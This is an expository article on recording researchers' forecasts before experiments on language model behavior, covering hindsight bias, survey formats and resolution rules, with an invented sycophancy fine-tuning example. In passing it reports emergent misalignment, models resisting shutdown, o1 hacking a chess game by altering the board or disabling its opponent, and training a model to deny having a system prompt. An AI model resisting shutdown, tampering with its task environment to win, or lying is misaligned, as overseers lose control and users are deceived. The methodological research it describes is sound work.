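# Recording researchers' predictions before experiments on language model behavior

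## Why predictions are recorded before an experiment

An experiment on language model behavior tests what a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes or does under conditions a researcher sets. In most of these experiments, the researcher writes a set of prompts, sometimes after fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model answers each prompt many times because its answer can change from run to run. A person then grades the answers against a written standard, or, when there are thousands of answers, a second language model, called a judge model, grades them. The result is usually a rate, such as the share of answers that contain a lie.

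Some results of this kind have startled the people who study them. After researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, it expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. The name for this is emergent misalignment: broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flaw. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call the result surprising because there is no apparent connection between the code and the ambition. A reader who meets the result together with an explanation may feel no surprise at all. Whether it really was surprising, and to whom, is a question about what people believed before they saw it, and the best evidence on that is what they wrote down at the time. (A later section reports how well researchers guessed this one.)

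### Hindsight bias

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld showed readers that they could find false results as obvious as real ones, as Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* recounts. Reviewing a large study of American soldiers in the Second World War, he listed several false findings with a plausible reason for each. For example, he wrote that better-educated men showed more psychoneurotic symptoms, and that Southerners stood the heat of the South Sea islands better than Northerners because they were used to hot weather. He then told readers that all the listed findings were false. The less educated men had shown more symptoms, and the Southerners had coped no better.

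Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once a result is known, that one would have predicted it. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the classic measurements. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event. One passage described the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal, and offered four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group gave each ending a probability from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the endings as the actual outcome, which was false for three of the groups.

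Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% probability on average. Students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%, although the question asked them to judge based on the passage. These averages correspond to odds of about 0.5 and 1.3. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the probability of the reported outcome was higher in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds roughly doubled, and they grew by the largest factor for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

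Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of that fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. A researcher who rereads a fine-tuning dataset after the model has turned hostile is in much the same position, and will find hints of that hostility in the data.

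Trying to set aside knowledge of the ending helped very little. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they had not known the ending, and their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not known it. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the ending. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

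The study closest to a researcher's own situation used real forecasts, meaning probabilities, numbers or ranges that people state for a result before they know it. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall the probabilities they had given. They remembered higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for the rest. Many events they had called very unlikely did happen, but almost none of the events they remembered calling very unlikely had happened.

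Attempts to replicate the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a standardized effect of 0.60, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. Both failures came from studies that also examined depressive symptoms. They are a reason to doubt that the bias is as dependable as 24 cases out of 24 would suggest, but they give researchers little reason to trust their memory, since people can't tell whether a particular recollection of theirs has shifted and writing a dated note takes only a few minutes.

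### What a forecast adds to a result

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment at Yale had forecasts to compare with its result. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes how an experimenter ordered 40 men, one at a time, to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer in a memory test, and to move up one level each time. The 30 levels ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the victim was playing a part, but the 40 men did not know that.

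Milgram gave 14 Yale seniors, all psychology majors, a detailed description of his experiment and asked them to predict how 100 hypothetical Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. They estimated that between 0 and 3 of the 100 would continue to the highest shock, 450 volts, with a mean estimate of 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) did so, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Psychiatrists did no better. They expected about one person in a thousand to give the highest shock, according to Milgram's later essay *The Perils of Obedience*.

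Fourteen students from one class are a small sample, and their close agreement does not prove what the whole profession thought, although the colleagues whom Milgram asked informally also doubted that many people would pass the switches marked Very Strong Shock. But without the forecasts, a reader could say that of course people obey a man in a laboratory coat. Milgram does not say when the students made their estimates. The timing hardly matters for the comparison as long as they did not know the outcome, and Fischhoff reports separate experiments in which people judged an unknown event alike whether it lay in the past or the future. The timing would matter more to a skeptic who wanted proof that the students did not know the outcome.

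In *Predict science to improve science* (*Science*, 2019), the economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt proposed that researchers systematically collect forecasts like these, and they expected three benefits. The most direct is that researchers can compare a result with prior beliefs. Scientists already judge new findings by how surprising they are, but they do so after seeing the result, when hindsight bias has already affected their judgment. A surprising result may also be a sign that something went wrong in the study, as Vivalt pointed out in *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* (The Conversation). In work on language models, the cause might be a faulty judge model or an error in the fine-tuning data.

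Their next argument concerned null results, findings of no significant effect, which journals seldom publish. A statistical test normally compares a result with zero. If experts forecast a large effect, a researcher can instead compare the result with their average forecast, and a null result can then show that the experts overestimated the effect. For safety research on models, this seems the most useful of the three arguments. A paper reporting that fine-tuning a model on insecure code changed nothing else about its behavior would be dull unless most of the field had expected the model to start misbehaving in other ways.

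Forecasts can also help researchers choose which experiments to run. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt imagine a team that has a dozen ideas for recruiting a more diverse police force but only enough participants to test three. If the team has kept its forecasts for several years and knows whose were accurate, it can drop the ideas that its better forecasters expect to fail, or test the ones it would learn most from.

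The proposal came with a website for collecting forecasts, the Social Science Prediction Platform. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt analyzed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, with 53,298 forecasts and known results for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments on average, but the average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect. This supports using forecasts to rank candidate experiments. Using them to decide how much data to collect is riskier, because a team that expects too large an effect will plan too small a study. The overestimation also means that disappointing results in these fields differ from what researchers expected fairly often, as the argument about null results requires.

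### Four kinds of record

A prediction can go on record in four ways, and each is evidence for something different.

A private prediction is a forecast that researchers write down and keep to themselves or share with a colleague. It protects the writer against the kind of misremembering found in the Nixon study. It is little evidence to anyone else, because outsiders cannot check when the file was written or see other predictions the same person may have recorded.

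A researcher can survey people who do not know the result and ask them to forecast it, as Milgram did. The survey can show that a particular group, given a particular description, expected a different result. If the description was vague, the forecasts may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to the finding. A survey also does not limit what the experimenter does afterwards. Someone who measures a fine-tuned model in forty ways can still choose the measure farthest from the forecasts as the headline result.

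Preregistration closes that gap. The researcher deposits the hypotheses, methods and analysis in a dated public record before collecting the data, and readers can then compare the published analysis with the plan. But a researcher may register a hypothesis without believing it, even one they would give a one in five chance of being true. The date is also weaker evidence that the plan came before the data when the experiment is on a model rather than on people. Recruiting several hundred participants takes time and leaves traces, whereas a researcher with access to a model can run the whole study in an afternoon, look at the answers, and register the plan that evening. The record proves when the researcher filed the plan, but readers mostly have to trust that no data existed by then.

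A registered report is an article that a journal reviews and accepts based on its plan, before the results exist. The journal then cannot reject the work for finding nothing, and reviewers can object to the design while it can still be changed. But the reviewers judge only the question and the method, so their acceptance does not show what anyone expected to find. Peer review also takes time, and a company may replace the model under study before the reviewers finish.

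For most experiments on models, it probably makes sense for researchers to include their own probability for each hypothesis in a preregistration, and to run a survey as well if they intend to call the result surprising. They can do both without a journal's cooperation.

### What is left when there is no record

Without a recorded prediction, a researcher can only recall what they expected. For example, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI systems that act on their own, published *Help keep AI under human control* in December 2025. The post describes tests in which models resisted being shut down "more than we expected", but it gives no figure for what Palisade had expected. It also describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program, by hacking, either altering the state of the board or disabling its opponent.

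In the comments below the post, a critic suggested that one could roughly guess the group's results from its opinions. A Palisade researcher replied that he or she had expected models to rewrite the file holding the board position if they had the opportunity and no other way to win. But the researcher had been unable to predict which models would do so, and the rates differed a great deal. Some of the strategies were also unexpected, such as trying to replace the opponent or running a separate copy of Stockfish to get moves from it. The researcher added that none of this was surprising in retrospect, but that it had not been predicted.

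There is no reason to doubt that this reply was made in good faith, and it draws the same distinctions a written forecast would have drawn. But it came after the results, in answer to a critic. The claim to have expected the board rewriting relies on the sort of memory that people in the Nixon study got wrong. The admissions of surprise are more believable because they run against hindsight bias, but surprise was also the best available answer to the charge that the results were guessable. "Expected" also has no number attached, so it could have meant one game in fifty or forty in fifty. Recording a predicted rate for each model before the first game would have settled all of this.

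Palisade Research says in the same post that current behavioral research mostly produces "existence proofs", demonstrations that a model can behave in some way under some conditions, and that these leave largely unexplained when and why the behavior occurs. One striking transcript is enough for an existence proof, whether or not anyone expected it, but it is not enough to explain when and why the model behaves that way.

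### Theories of model behavior

Several such accounts are psychological theories, which explain a model's behavior by traits, personas, goals or beliefs without describing its computations. A prominent example is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set out in February 2026. According to this model, a language model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, during pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users of a chat product mainly interact with this character.

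Under this theory, a researcher can predict the effect of fine-tuning by asking what sort of character would give the training answer to the training prompt, and expecting the Assistant to become more like that character. Someone who adds security holes to a program without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such examples makes the Assistant more malicious in general, which is called emergent misalignment. A later finding was that this broad misalignment does not appear when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code. The theory's explanation is that writing bad code on request is not a sign of bad character.

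It is a good explanation, but it came after the results. Marks and colleagues say that it "accounts for" several surprising findings already in the literature. They also say that the underlying ideas are not theirs and go back to at least 2022, so parts of the theory are older than the findings. It is harder to say whether someone who knew those parts would have forecast emergent misalignment. Careless programmers also write insecure code, and a model that took on that character would give sloppy answers but would not want to rule the world. Forecasting from the theory requires deciding beforehand how much weight to give the malicious character and how much to give the careless one.

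The theory is also flexible in another way. Models make mistakes that no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Marks and colleagues attribute these to the underlying model trying to play the character but lacking the ability. They may well be right. But if human-like behavior counts as evidence for the theory and strange behavior is explained as poor acting, few results can count against it after the fact. Marks and colleagues themselves concede that it is often hard to judge whether a given behavior is evidence for the theory. Fischhoff made the general point in 1975 that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them put their own hypotheses to "inordinately weak tests" and find little reason to change them.

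A forecast made before an experiment is a stronger test, and researchers can derive some from the persona selection model. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives before a conversation, confidential. The developer could train it to deny having a system prompt or to say that it cannot share it. Marks and colleagues predict that training the model to deny having one will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. Someone who finds that plausible can specify, before anyone trains the model, how much more often it will lie, on which questions, and who will grade the answers.

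## Turning a planned experiment into questions that can be scored

Researchers can turn a prediction, such as that some training will make a model more willing to lie, into questions that can be scored in five steps. They choose the outcome measure, describe the setup, choose the answer format, state in advance which measured result counts as which answer (the resolution rule), and test the wording on someone who does not know the study.

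In an invented experiment, a team fine-tunes a chat model on 2,000 flattering replies to customers of an online shop. The team suspects that the model will also start agreeing with users who are wrong about other things. The team writes 500 messages in which a user makes a false claim, such as that antibiotics cure colds, and asks for help based on it. The model answers each message once, and a judge model marks whether the answer endorses the claim. Before fine-tuning, the model endorsed the claim in 20 of the 500 answers, or 4%.

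### Choosing the outcome measure

A question about a trait such as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, needs a specific measure. Here that measure is the share of the 500 answers that endorse a false claim. If the team asks only whether the model will become more sycophantic, one forecaster may take that to mean extra compliments, and another that the model will drop a correct answer when a user objects. Both could say 70% and be predicting different things, and the team could later report whichever behavior had increased.

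The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of behavior. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study of emergent misalignment relied on 8 questions its researchers had picked afterward because they showed interesting behavior. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to those questions about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the 48 questions the researchers had registered beforehand. A forecast of 7% would be badly wrong for the 8 questions but nearly perfect for the 48.

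A multiple-choice test needs no judge model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, used such tests to build over 5,000 forecasting questions on whether a particular dataset would make a particular model worse in a particular way. In one of their items on sycophancy, a user proposes to put an entire savings account into high-risk investments, and one of the four answers is that the user's instinct is "spot on". The measure is how often the model picks that answer. This leaves little to interpret, but Chen and colleagues call it a proxy for what models do in open conversation. When they used their forecasting method to remove suspect examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but an audit of the models' open-ended behavior found little advantage. The invented team cares about conversations with users, so it keeps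 the written answers and accepts that it needs a judge model.

A single rate also may not show what has changed in the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models that have the same overall rate of misaligned answers but different profiles of behavior, and warns that misalignment can be hard to tell from a general loss of ability after fine-tuning. For example, a sycophantic model and a model that has lost medical knowledge can both agree that antibiotics cure colds. The team therefore uses only claims that the model rejects before the training when asked about them neutrally, and plans to repeat the neutral questions afterward.

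### Describing the setup

The description of the experiment should fill one or two pages and the whole survey should take 10 to 15 minutes, according to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide*. The description should cover who or what the researchers are testing, the sample size, the treatments, the timing and how they measure the outcome. Many forecasters like to reread it while they answer, so the platform recommends a link that opens it in a separate window.

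The information that Chen and colleagues gave their forecasters is a good template for experiments on models. Their forecasters were language models, but people would need much the same things: a definition of the behavior with ten sample questions, a preview of the training data, a description of the model that includes its rate of bad answers before training, and the criterion for counting a result as a rise. The invented team provides ten of the flattering replies, five of the 500 messages, the judge's exact instructions, and the 4% starting rate. Without the starting rate, forecasters would have to guess it as well as the change, and nobody could tell afterward which guess was wrong.

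### Choosing the answer format

Four formats are in common use.

| Format | What the answers reveal | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an event | How likely people think one particular result is | The researcher must choose a threshold, and the answers show little about results far from it |
| Numerical estimate with an 80% range | The size people expect and how unsure they are | More effort per question; wild entries can distort the average |
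| Ranking of conditions | Which treatment people think matters most, even if they misjudge the level | No sizes, and near-ties are hard to resolve |
| Rating of a list that mixes real and invented results | Whether people can tell what happened from what plausibly could have | The results must already exist, and fair inventions are hard to write |

A forecaster who gives a 60% chance that a rate will increase by at least 10 points may be expecting an increase of 12 points or 50. Asking for probabilities at several thresholds, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 points, recovers most of the missing information about the size of the expected increase. The survey software should check that the probabilities never rise as the threshold rises.

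When forecasters give an 80% range, they think the result has a 10% chance of falling below it and a 10% chance of falling above it. They need to know that the range is for the measured result, which will differ from the model's true rate by chance. The prompts in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) explicitly ask for both uncertainty about the effect and sampling variability. Asking for the two ends of the range before the best estimate may help. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017), a paper on questioning medical experts, suggests that two bounds may reduce anchoring, the habit of starting from one number and adjusting too little, since an expert cannot start from two numbers at once.

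Asking forecasters for a range is also more useful than asking how confident they feel. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters on the platform were, if anything, less accurate. With 80% ranges, the researcher can check whether about 80% of the results fall inside them.

A forecast can be wrong about the order of the conditions, the size of the results, or both. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and counted how many were returned. Economists predicted return rates of 69% for wallets with no money, 69% with about $13 and 66% with about $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. A ranking question would have shown that the economists were wrong about the effect of money, but not that they had overestimated the return rate for wallets with no money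 by 30 percentage points.

Rankings are hard to predict, even for specialists. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, found that experts forecast better than non-experts, except when accuracy was measured by how well they ranked the treatments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), groups of five researchers judged which of two ideas in their own area of language research had worked better. The majority was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, which is about chance. When a ranking is this uncertain, it is better to ask forecasters for the probability that each condition will rank first, so that they can express doubt.

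The mixed list suits a researcher who already has results and wants to know whether outsiders find them obvious. Its weakness is that people readily accept whatever they read, as Lazarsfeld's readers did with his false findings about soldiers. Read the Sequences recounts that students tested by Daphna Baratz rated both a finding and its opposite as what they "would have predicted". *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a 1995 study by Wong in which people read about studies of teaching methods with either the real result or its opposite, and rated results as more obvious when an explanation came with them. The paper's own two experiments found little sign of either effect, so their size is uncertain. A researcher can easily leave out the explanations and ask how likely each item is to be true, which penalizes a respondent who agrees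 with everything.

Researchers can also pair each real result with an altered one. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), 171 neuroscience experts chose between an original abstract and a version with a changed result, and picked the original 63.4% of the time. The researchers took care to keep the altered abstracts coherent. A list of fine-tuning results would need the same care, because forecasters could spot an invented finding by its clumsier wording.

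### What the 2020 pilot found about formats

In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) ran an experiment to test whether the layout of a question changes the answers. They used three large field trials whose results nobody knew yet: home visits to encourage HIV testing in Mozambique, teacher training in Rwanda, and transfers of cash, assets and food to poor households. The 106 participants, mostly academics and doctoral students, gave 772 forecasts of the effects. To compare trials, the researchers expressed all forecasts in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome varies from person to person.

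They varied four features at random. Before forecasting, people saw an example that used an effect of either 0.1 or 0.3 standard deviations. Some answered in standard deviations and others in natural units such as percentages. Some typed a number and others moved a slider, which ended at either 0.5 or 1.0 standard deviations in each direction.

The example, the units and the choice between typing and sliding made almost no difference to forecasts, which averaged 0.16 or 0.17 in every group. But people with the short slider forecast an average effect of 0.12, while people with the long one forecast 0.21. Only one person with the short slider chose its maximum, so the scale was not cutting off high answers. The whole distribution shifted, perhaps because people took the ends of the scale as a hint about what was plausible, or anchored on them.

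Only 33 people used the short slider and 37 the long one, and the trials were still running, so the pilot cannot show which format was more accurate. The pilot paper concludes that researchers who compare forecasts across studies should keep the slider range the same. Typing a number avoids the need to choose a range, but it made the answers more spread out (a standard deviation of 0.25, against 0.16 for sliders). For a rate between 0% and 100%, a sensible choice is a box that accepts any number in that range, with the answers summarized by their median, which a few extreme answers hardly affect.

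### Fixing the resolution rule

For the flattery experiment, the team writes three questions:

- **Threshold.** After the training, will the model endorse the false claim in at least 70 of the 500 answers (14%), which is 10 percentage points above its rate before? Give a probability.
- **Estimate.** In what percentage of the 500 answers will the trained model endorse the false claim? Give the ends of an 80% range, then your best estimate.
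- **Variants.** The team will train three copies of the model on 2,000 replies each. In version A, the replies compliment the customer; this is the dataset in the other two questions. In version B, they tell customers that their complaints are justified, without other praise. Version C has the replies from version A, but every prompt instructs the model to flatter. Which version will have the highest rate of endorsed claims? Give probabilities for A, B, C and "no clear winner", which means that the top two rates are less than 5 points apart.

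The margins in these rules are based on sampling noise. If a model endorses a false claim with probability p, the standard error of the rate measured on n separate answers is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At a rate of 20% and 500 answers, this is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. If the team repeated the test with 500 new messages, the rate could easily come out at 17% or 23% even if the model hadn't changed. When two versions both have rates near 20%, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a lead of less than 5 points does not count as a win.

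A threshold of 1 point would be useless because two tests of an unchanged model with a true rate of 4% would show a rise of at least 1 point about one time in five. Chance alone will practically never produce a rise of 10 points. But noise still matters near that threshold, since a trained model with a true rate of 16% would fall short of 70 endorsements about one time in ten. Forecasters should account for this in their probabilities, which requires knowing the number of answers.

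This calculation assumes 500 different messages. With 50 messages and ten answers to each, the standard error could be as high as 5.7 points if the model always answered a given message the same way. Results also vary between training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code twice each, changing only the random seed. Two models became significantly misaligned both times, and three did so only once. The invented team can do only one training run per version, so its rule is to count the first completed run, though averaging several would be better.

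Fine-tuning on almost anything can shift a model's behavior a little, so a statistically significant rise may not be due to the flattery in the training data. Chen and colleagues count a rise only if it passes a significance test and exceeds the drift that the same model shows after training on harmless data. The threshold question about the flattery model doesn't account for this drift, and would resolve as yes even if training on ordinary polite replies had the same effect. The team therefore trains a control model on 2,000 neutral replies, and tells forecasters that it will report the control's rate but not use it to resolve the questions.

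Changing the judge model can change the outcome of a question. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports scores from two judges. With the second judge, one system's score rose from 0.756 to 0.822 and another's fell from 0.532 to 0.498. A third fell from 0.545 to 0.296, although the second judge returned no usable grades in 72 of 624 test windows. Any of these shifts could change the outcome of a question whose threshold was close to the score. When the behavior is rare, judges can also agree often by chance. Two judges who each marked a random 4% of the answers as showing the behavior would agree on about 92% of all answers. For this reason, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

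In *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), the researchers had registered that a kappa below 0.60 between human graders and the judge would trigger new grading instructions and a complete regrade. They obtained 0.23 and list this rule among their deviations from the plan. Before the invented team collects forecasts, it should settle the judge's exact version and instructions, what happens to answers the judge fails to grade, and which model will regrade both the old and the new answers if the provider withdraws the judge. Software can enforce part of this. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked the prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before the runs, and their program stops if a provider returns a model version other than the one they named.

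A clear rule can still fail to measure what the team wants to know. The team could count only answers that contain the words "you're right", which would require no judge, and nobody would dispute the count. But a model that writes a plan for treating a cold with antibiotics without using those words would count as honest. *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes this as a tradeoff between a question's ambiguity and how well it matches what the person asking wants to know. Using a judge model, with a named person to decide borderline cases, gives up some clarity for a better match.

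It is also a mistake to choose the threshold after a pilot. Suppose the team had first trained the model on a few hundred replies and seen a rate of 22%. If it then asked outsiders whether the rate would rise by at least 10 points, it would already have a good idea of the answer, and it could choose the threshold that made the outsiders look most mistaken. Measuring the untrained model's 4% rate beforehand is fine, because forecasters receive that number too. If a rule has to change after a pilot, the researchers should say so and report the result under both the old and new rules. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgments, lists seventeen amendments to its plan and whether any model data existed at the time of each. One amendment changed the rule on unstable judgments after the pilot, and the paper gives the verdict under both versions.

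### Questions that give away the answer

Few people would think to ask "Will a model trained to write insecure code say that it wants to rule the world?" unless a model had done so. A forecaster who reads the question can therefore raise their probability without knowing anything about language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls this logical leakage and gives an example from tests on past events. Journalists write little about a company after it shuts down, so few people looking back would write a question about its later revenue, which is zero. Someone who is asked about a company's revenue can therefore guess that it survived.

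There is some evidence that hints affect forecasts less than one might fear. Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, asked 280 academics and policy staff to predict the results of a trial in Pakistan in which politicians sent recorded phone messages to voters. Half of them were told beforehand that there had been a pilot. This had no significant effect on their forecasts, although the researchers expected it to raise them because funders are more likely to expand a program that worked. But forecasts were often more than five times the real effects, so the forecasters may already have been too optimistic for a hint to raise their forecasts much. Mentioning a pilot is also a much weaker hint than describing a startling result in the question.

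The Social Science Prediction Platform warns that researchers who wait for the results may ask only about the "unusual" ones. It is best to write the questions before training and ask about every outcome in the plan, including the dull ones. The flattery survey could add questions about reply length, the number of refusals and the answers to neutral questions, although each would take up some of the survey's 15 minutes. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a questionnaire about a maze-solving network, TurnTrout promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive and asked readers not to infer anything from the fact that they were shared.

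The threshold is also a hint, as the pilot's slider scales may have been. A forecaster who has just read "at least 10 percentage points" may give an estimate near 14%. The team should ask for the estimate on a page before the threshold appears and stop forecasters from going back to change it, even though they often ask for a back button.

### Testing the wording

Lenzner and Menold (2016), in *Question Wording*, divide answering a survey question into four tasks: understanding the question, retrieving information from memory, forming a judgment, and fitting that judgment to the format provided. A tester who knows nothing about the study can do these tasks aloud while a researcher listens without helping. If the tester thinks that "endorse" includes politely ignoring a false claim, or types 0.14 for 14%, the wording needs revision. One of TurnTrout's respondents asked what "more promising"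 and "we will conclude" meant in one of the items. A single test reader would probably have raised the same problem before the questionnaire went out.

The resolution rule also needs testing. The researcher can make up a few awkward results, such as 69 endorsements out of 500, 72 endorsements with 12 answers that the judge could not grade, or version B ahead of version A by exactly 5 points, and ask two colleagues to resolve the questions separately for each one. If the colleagues disagree about any of them, the team can still fix the rule, because it does not yet know which answer it would prefer.

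## Choosing forecasters and collecting their answers

Once the flattery team has questions that two colleagues resolve the same way, it needs forecasters. Whom it should ask depends on what kind of conclusion it wants to draw. If 40 researchers who regularly fine-tune models expect almost no change, and the model then endorses a third of the false claims, the team can say the result surprised specialists. The same forecasts from 40 internet volunteers would support a much weaker conclusion.

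### Whom to ask

Each team member should write down a forecast, even if nobody outside the team does, because the team knows the training data and the judge model best. Team members are also the most likely to hope for a large effect. The economists McKenzie and Miguel write in *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?* that researchers mostly launch a study because they think or hope the intervention will work.

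To claim that a result is surprising, a team needs predictions from specialists who study fine-tuned models but have had nothing to do with the project. The team should report how many specialists it invited and how many answered. If it invites 200 and 25 reply, those 25 may be the ones who already found the idea plausible.

A team testing a theory should ask for forecasts from people who hold it and people who hold a rival one. A supporter of the persona selection model may expect training on the flattering replies to turn the Assistant into a flatterer everywhere, while a skeptic may expect the model to flatter shop customers and otherwise stay the same. Each should give the numbers for their own side, since a critic has little reason to work out the best forecast from a theory they reject. If both sides predict about 15%, the experiment cannot favor either theory, and the team should learn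 that before paying for the training.

Forecasts from non-specialists show what the public expects of AI systems, and those expectations can be badly wrong. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid people to predict how a generative AI would choose in economic problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's choice, and people's predictions were highly correlated with their own choices.

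AsPredicted's *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), an anonymous preregistration that appears to be the plan for this experiment, describes the procedure. The researchers planned to recruit 300 US residents. Participants would answer nine of ten questions themselves, see the exact query that GPT-4o (an OpenAI model) had received, and then predict its average answer to all ten. Answering first may make people rely more on their own choices when they predict the model's, which would exaggerate the effect. Even so, laypeople's forecasts of a model seem to partly reflect what they would do themselves.

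Language models can also make forecasts, and Chen and colleagues found that theirs performed well above chance. But using models as forecasters raises separate problems, which a later section covers.

### Who forecasts accurately

DellaVigna and Pope's 2018 study is the classic test of whether expertise improves forecasts. Online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes under different rates of pay and psychological inducements. The researchers showed 208 academic experts the results of three conditions and asked them to forecast the average number of key presses in 15 others. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts' forecasts. Academic rank, citations and field were not correlated with accuracy, although experts as a group forecast the numbers more accurately than non-experts.

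The 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform are a much broader test than that single task. More than 4,700 people made forecasts for them, and about 34,000 of the forecasts have a known result. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but that expertise in a study's field did not increase accuracy. People who forecast well in one study tended to do so in others, and a small group of "superforecasters" stood out for their accuracy. A panel of motivated regular forecasters was also more accurate, but people who simply returned repeatedly were not.

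The average forecast in these projects was too high but still informative, so a researcher can correct it. If past forecasts for a kind of study have been about twice the real effects, the researcher can halve the next one. DellaVigna and Vivalt construct "optimal forecasts" this way, shrinking the average and giving more weight to people with good forecasting records. The correction depends on the projects used to estimate it, and a third of these have no results yet. Researchers also chose to post their projects, so the projects are not a random sample of social science.

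In July 2025, DellaVigna and Vivalt also posted *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* on the platform, asking people to predict the results of the pair's own analysis of forecasters.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioral scientists were consistently no better than simple heuristics and models at predicting behavior, and were often worse. They also overestimated the effects of behavioral interventions and how often published psychology would replicate. A team can avoid giving its experts too much credit by recording a few mechanical forecasts alongside theirs. For the flattery experiment, one could be "no change from 4%" and another could be the average rise in earlier fine-tuning experiments of the same kind.

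These findings support choosing forecasters by their past accuracy where a record exists. A new team will not have records, so its best substitute is probably a mixed group of forecasters that it can select from later, once they have records.

### How many people, and why they answer separately

A single expert's forecast is not very reliable. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics on seven large experiments, and only 65% of individual experts could tell which of two policies would have the larger effect. Averaging several people's forecasts cancels some of their errors, and the calculation is in the section on scoring.

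The number of forecasters needed depends on how precisely the team wants to estimate the group's average forecast. If forecasts of a rate have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, the average of ten forecasts has a standard error of 4.7 points, and the average of 50 has one of 2.1. Ten specialists are enough to show that a group expected roughly 5% when the result was 40%, but too few to show that specialists and laypeople expected different things unless the gap is large. Surveys on the Social Science Prediction Platform typically get about 50 responses, according to its newsletter, and that number is a reasonable target for a group the team wants to describe.

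This arithmetic assumes that people's errors are independent. If the head of the laboratory says "30%, surely" in a meeting and 20 colleagues then write numbers near 30%, the team has recorded something close to one opinion, and the narrow spread will look like independent agreement. Each person should therefore submit a forecast before any discussion and without seeing anyone else's. The group can then discuss the question and forecast again, as long as the team keeps both sets. The second set may be more accurate, because someone may tell the group about a relevant experiment, but only the first shows what people believed on their own.

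### Incentives, anonymity and reasons

When the Social Science Prediction Platform opened in 2020, Bogdanoski and Hoeberling announced a $25 payment for each of the first 200 graduate students to complete ten predictions. Paying for participation encourages people to respond, but someone who clicks through the survey in a minute earns as much as someone who thinks about the answers.

If forecasters are paid for accuracy, the formula must let them expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, asked researchers for the probability that data from an online game would support each of 22 hypotheses about what motivates groups to innovate. They drew one participant and one hypothesis at random and paid 100 × (1 − (x − p)²) dollars, where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if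 the data supported the hypothesis and 0 if they did not. A participant who believes the chance is 70% can expect $79 for reporting 70% and $70 for reporting 100%.

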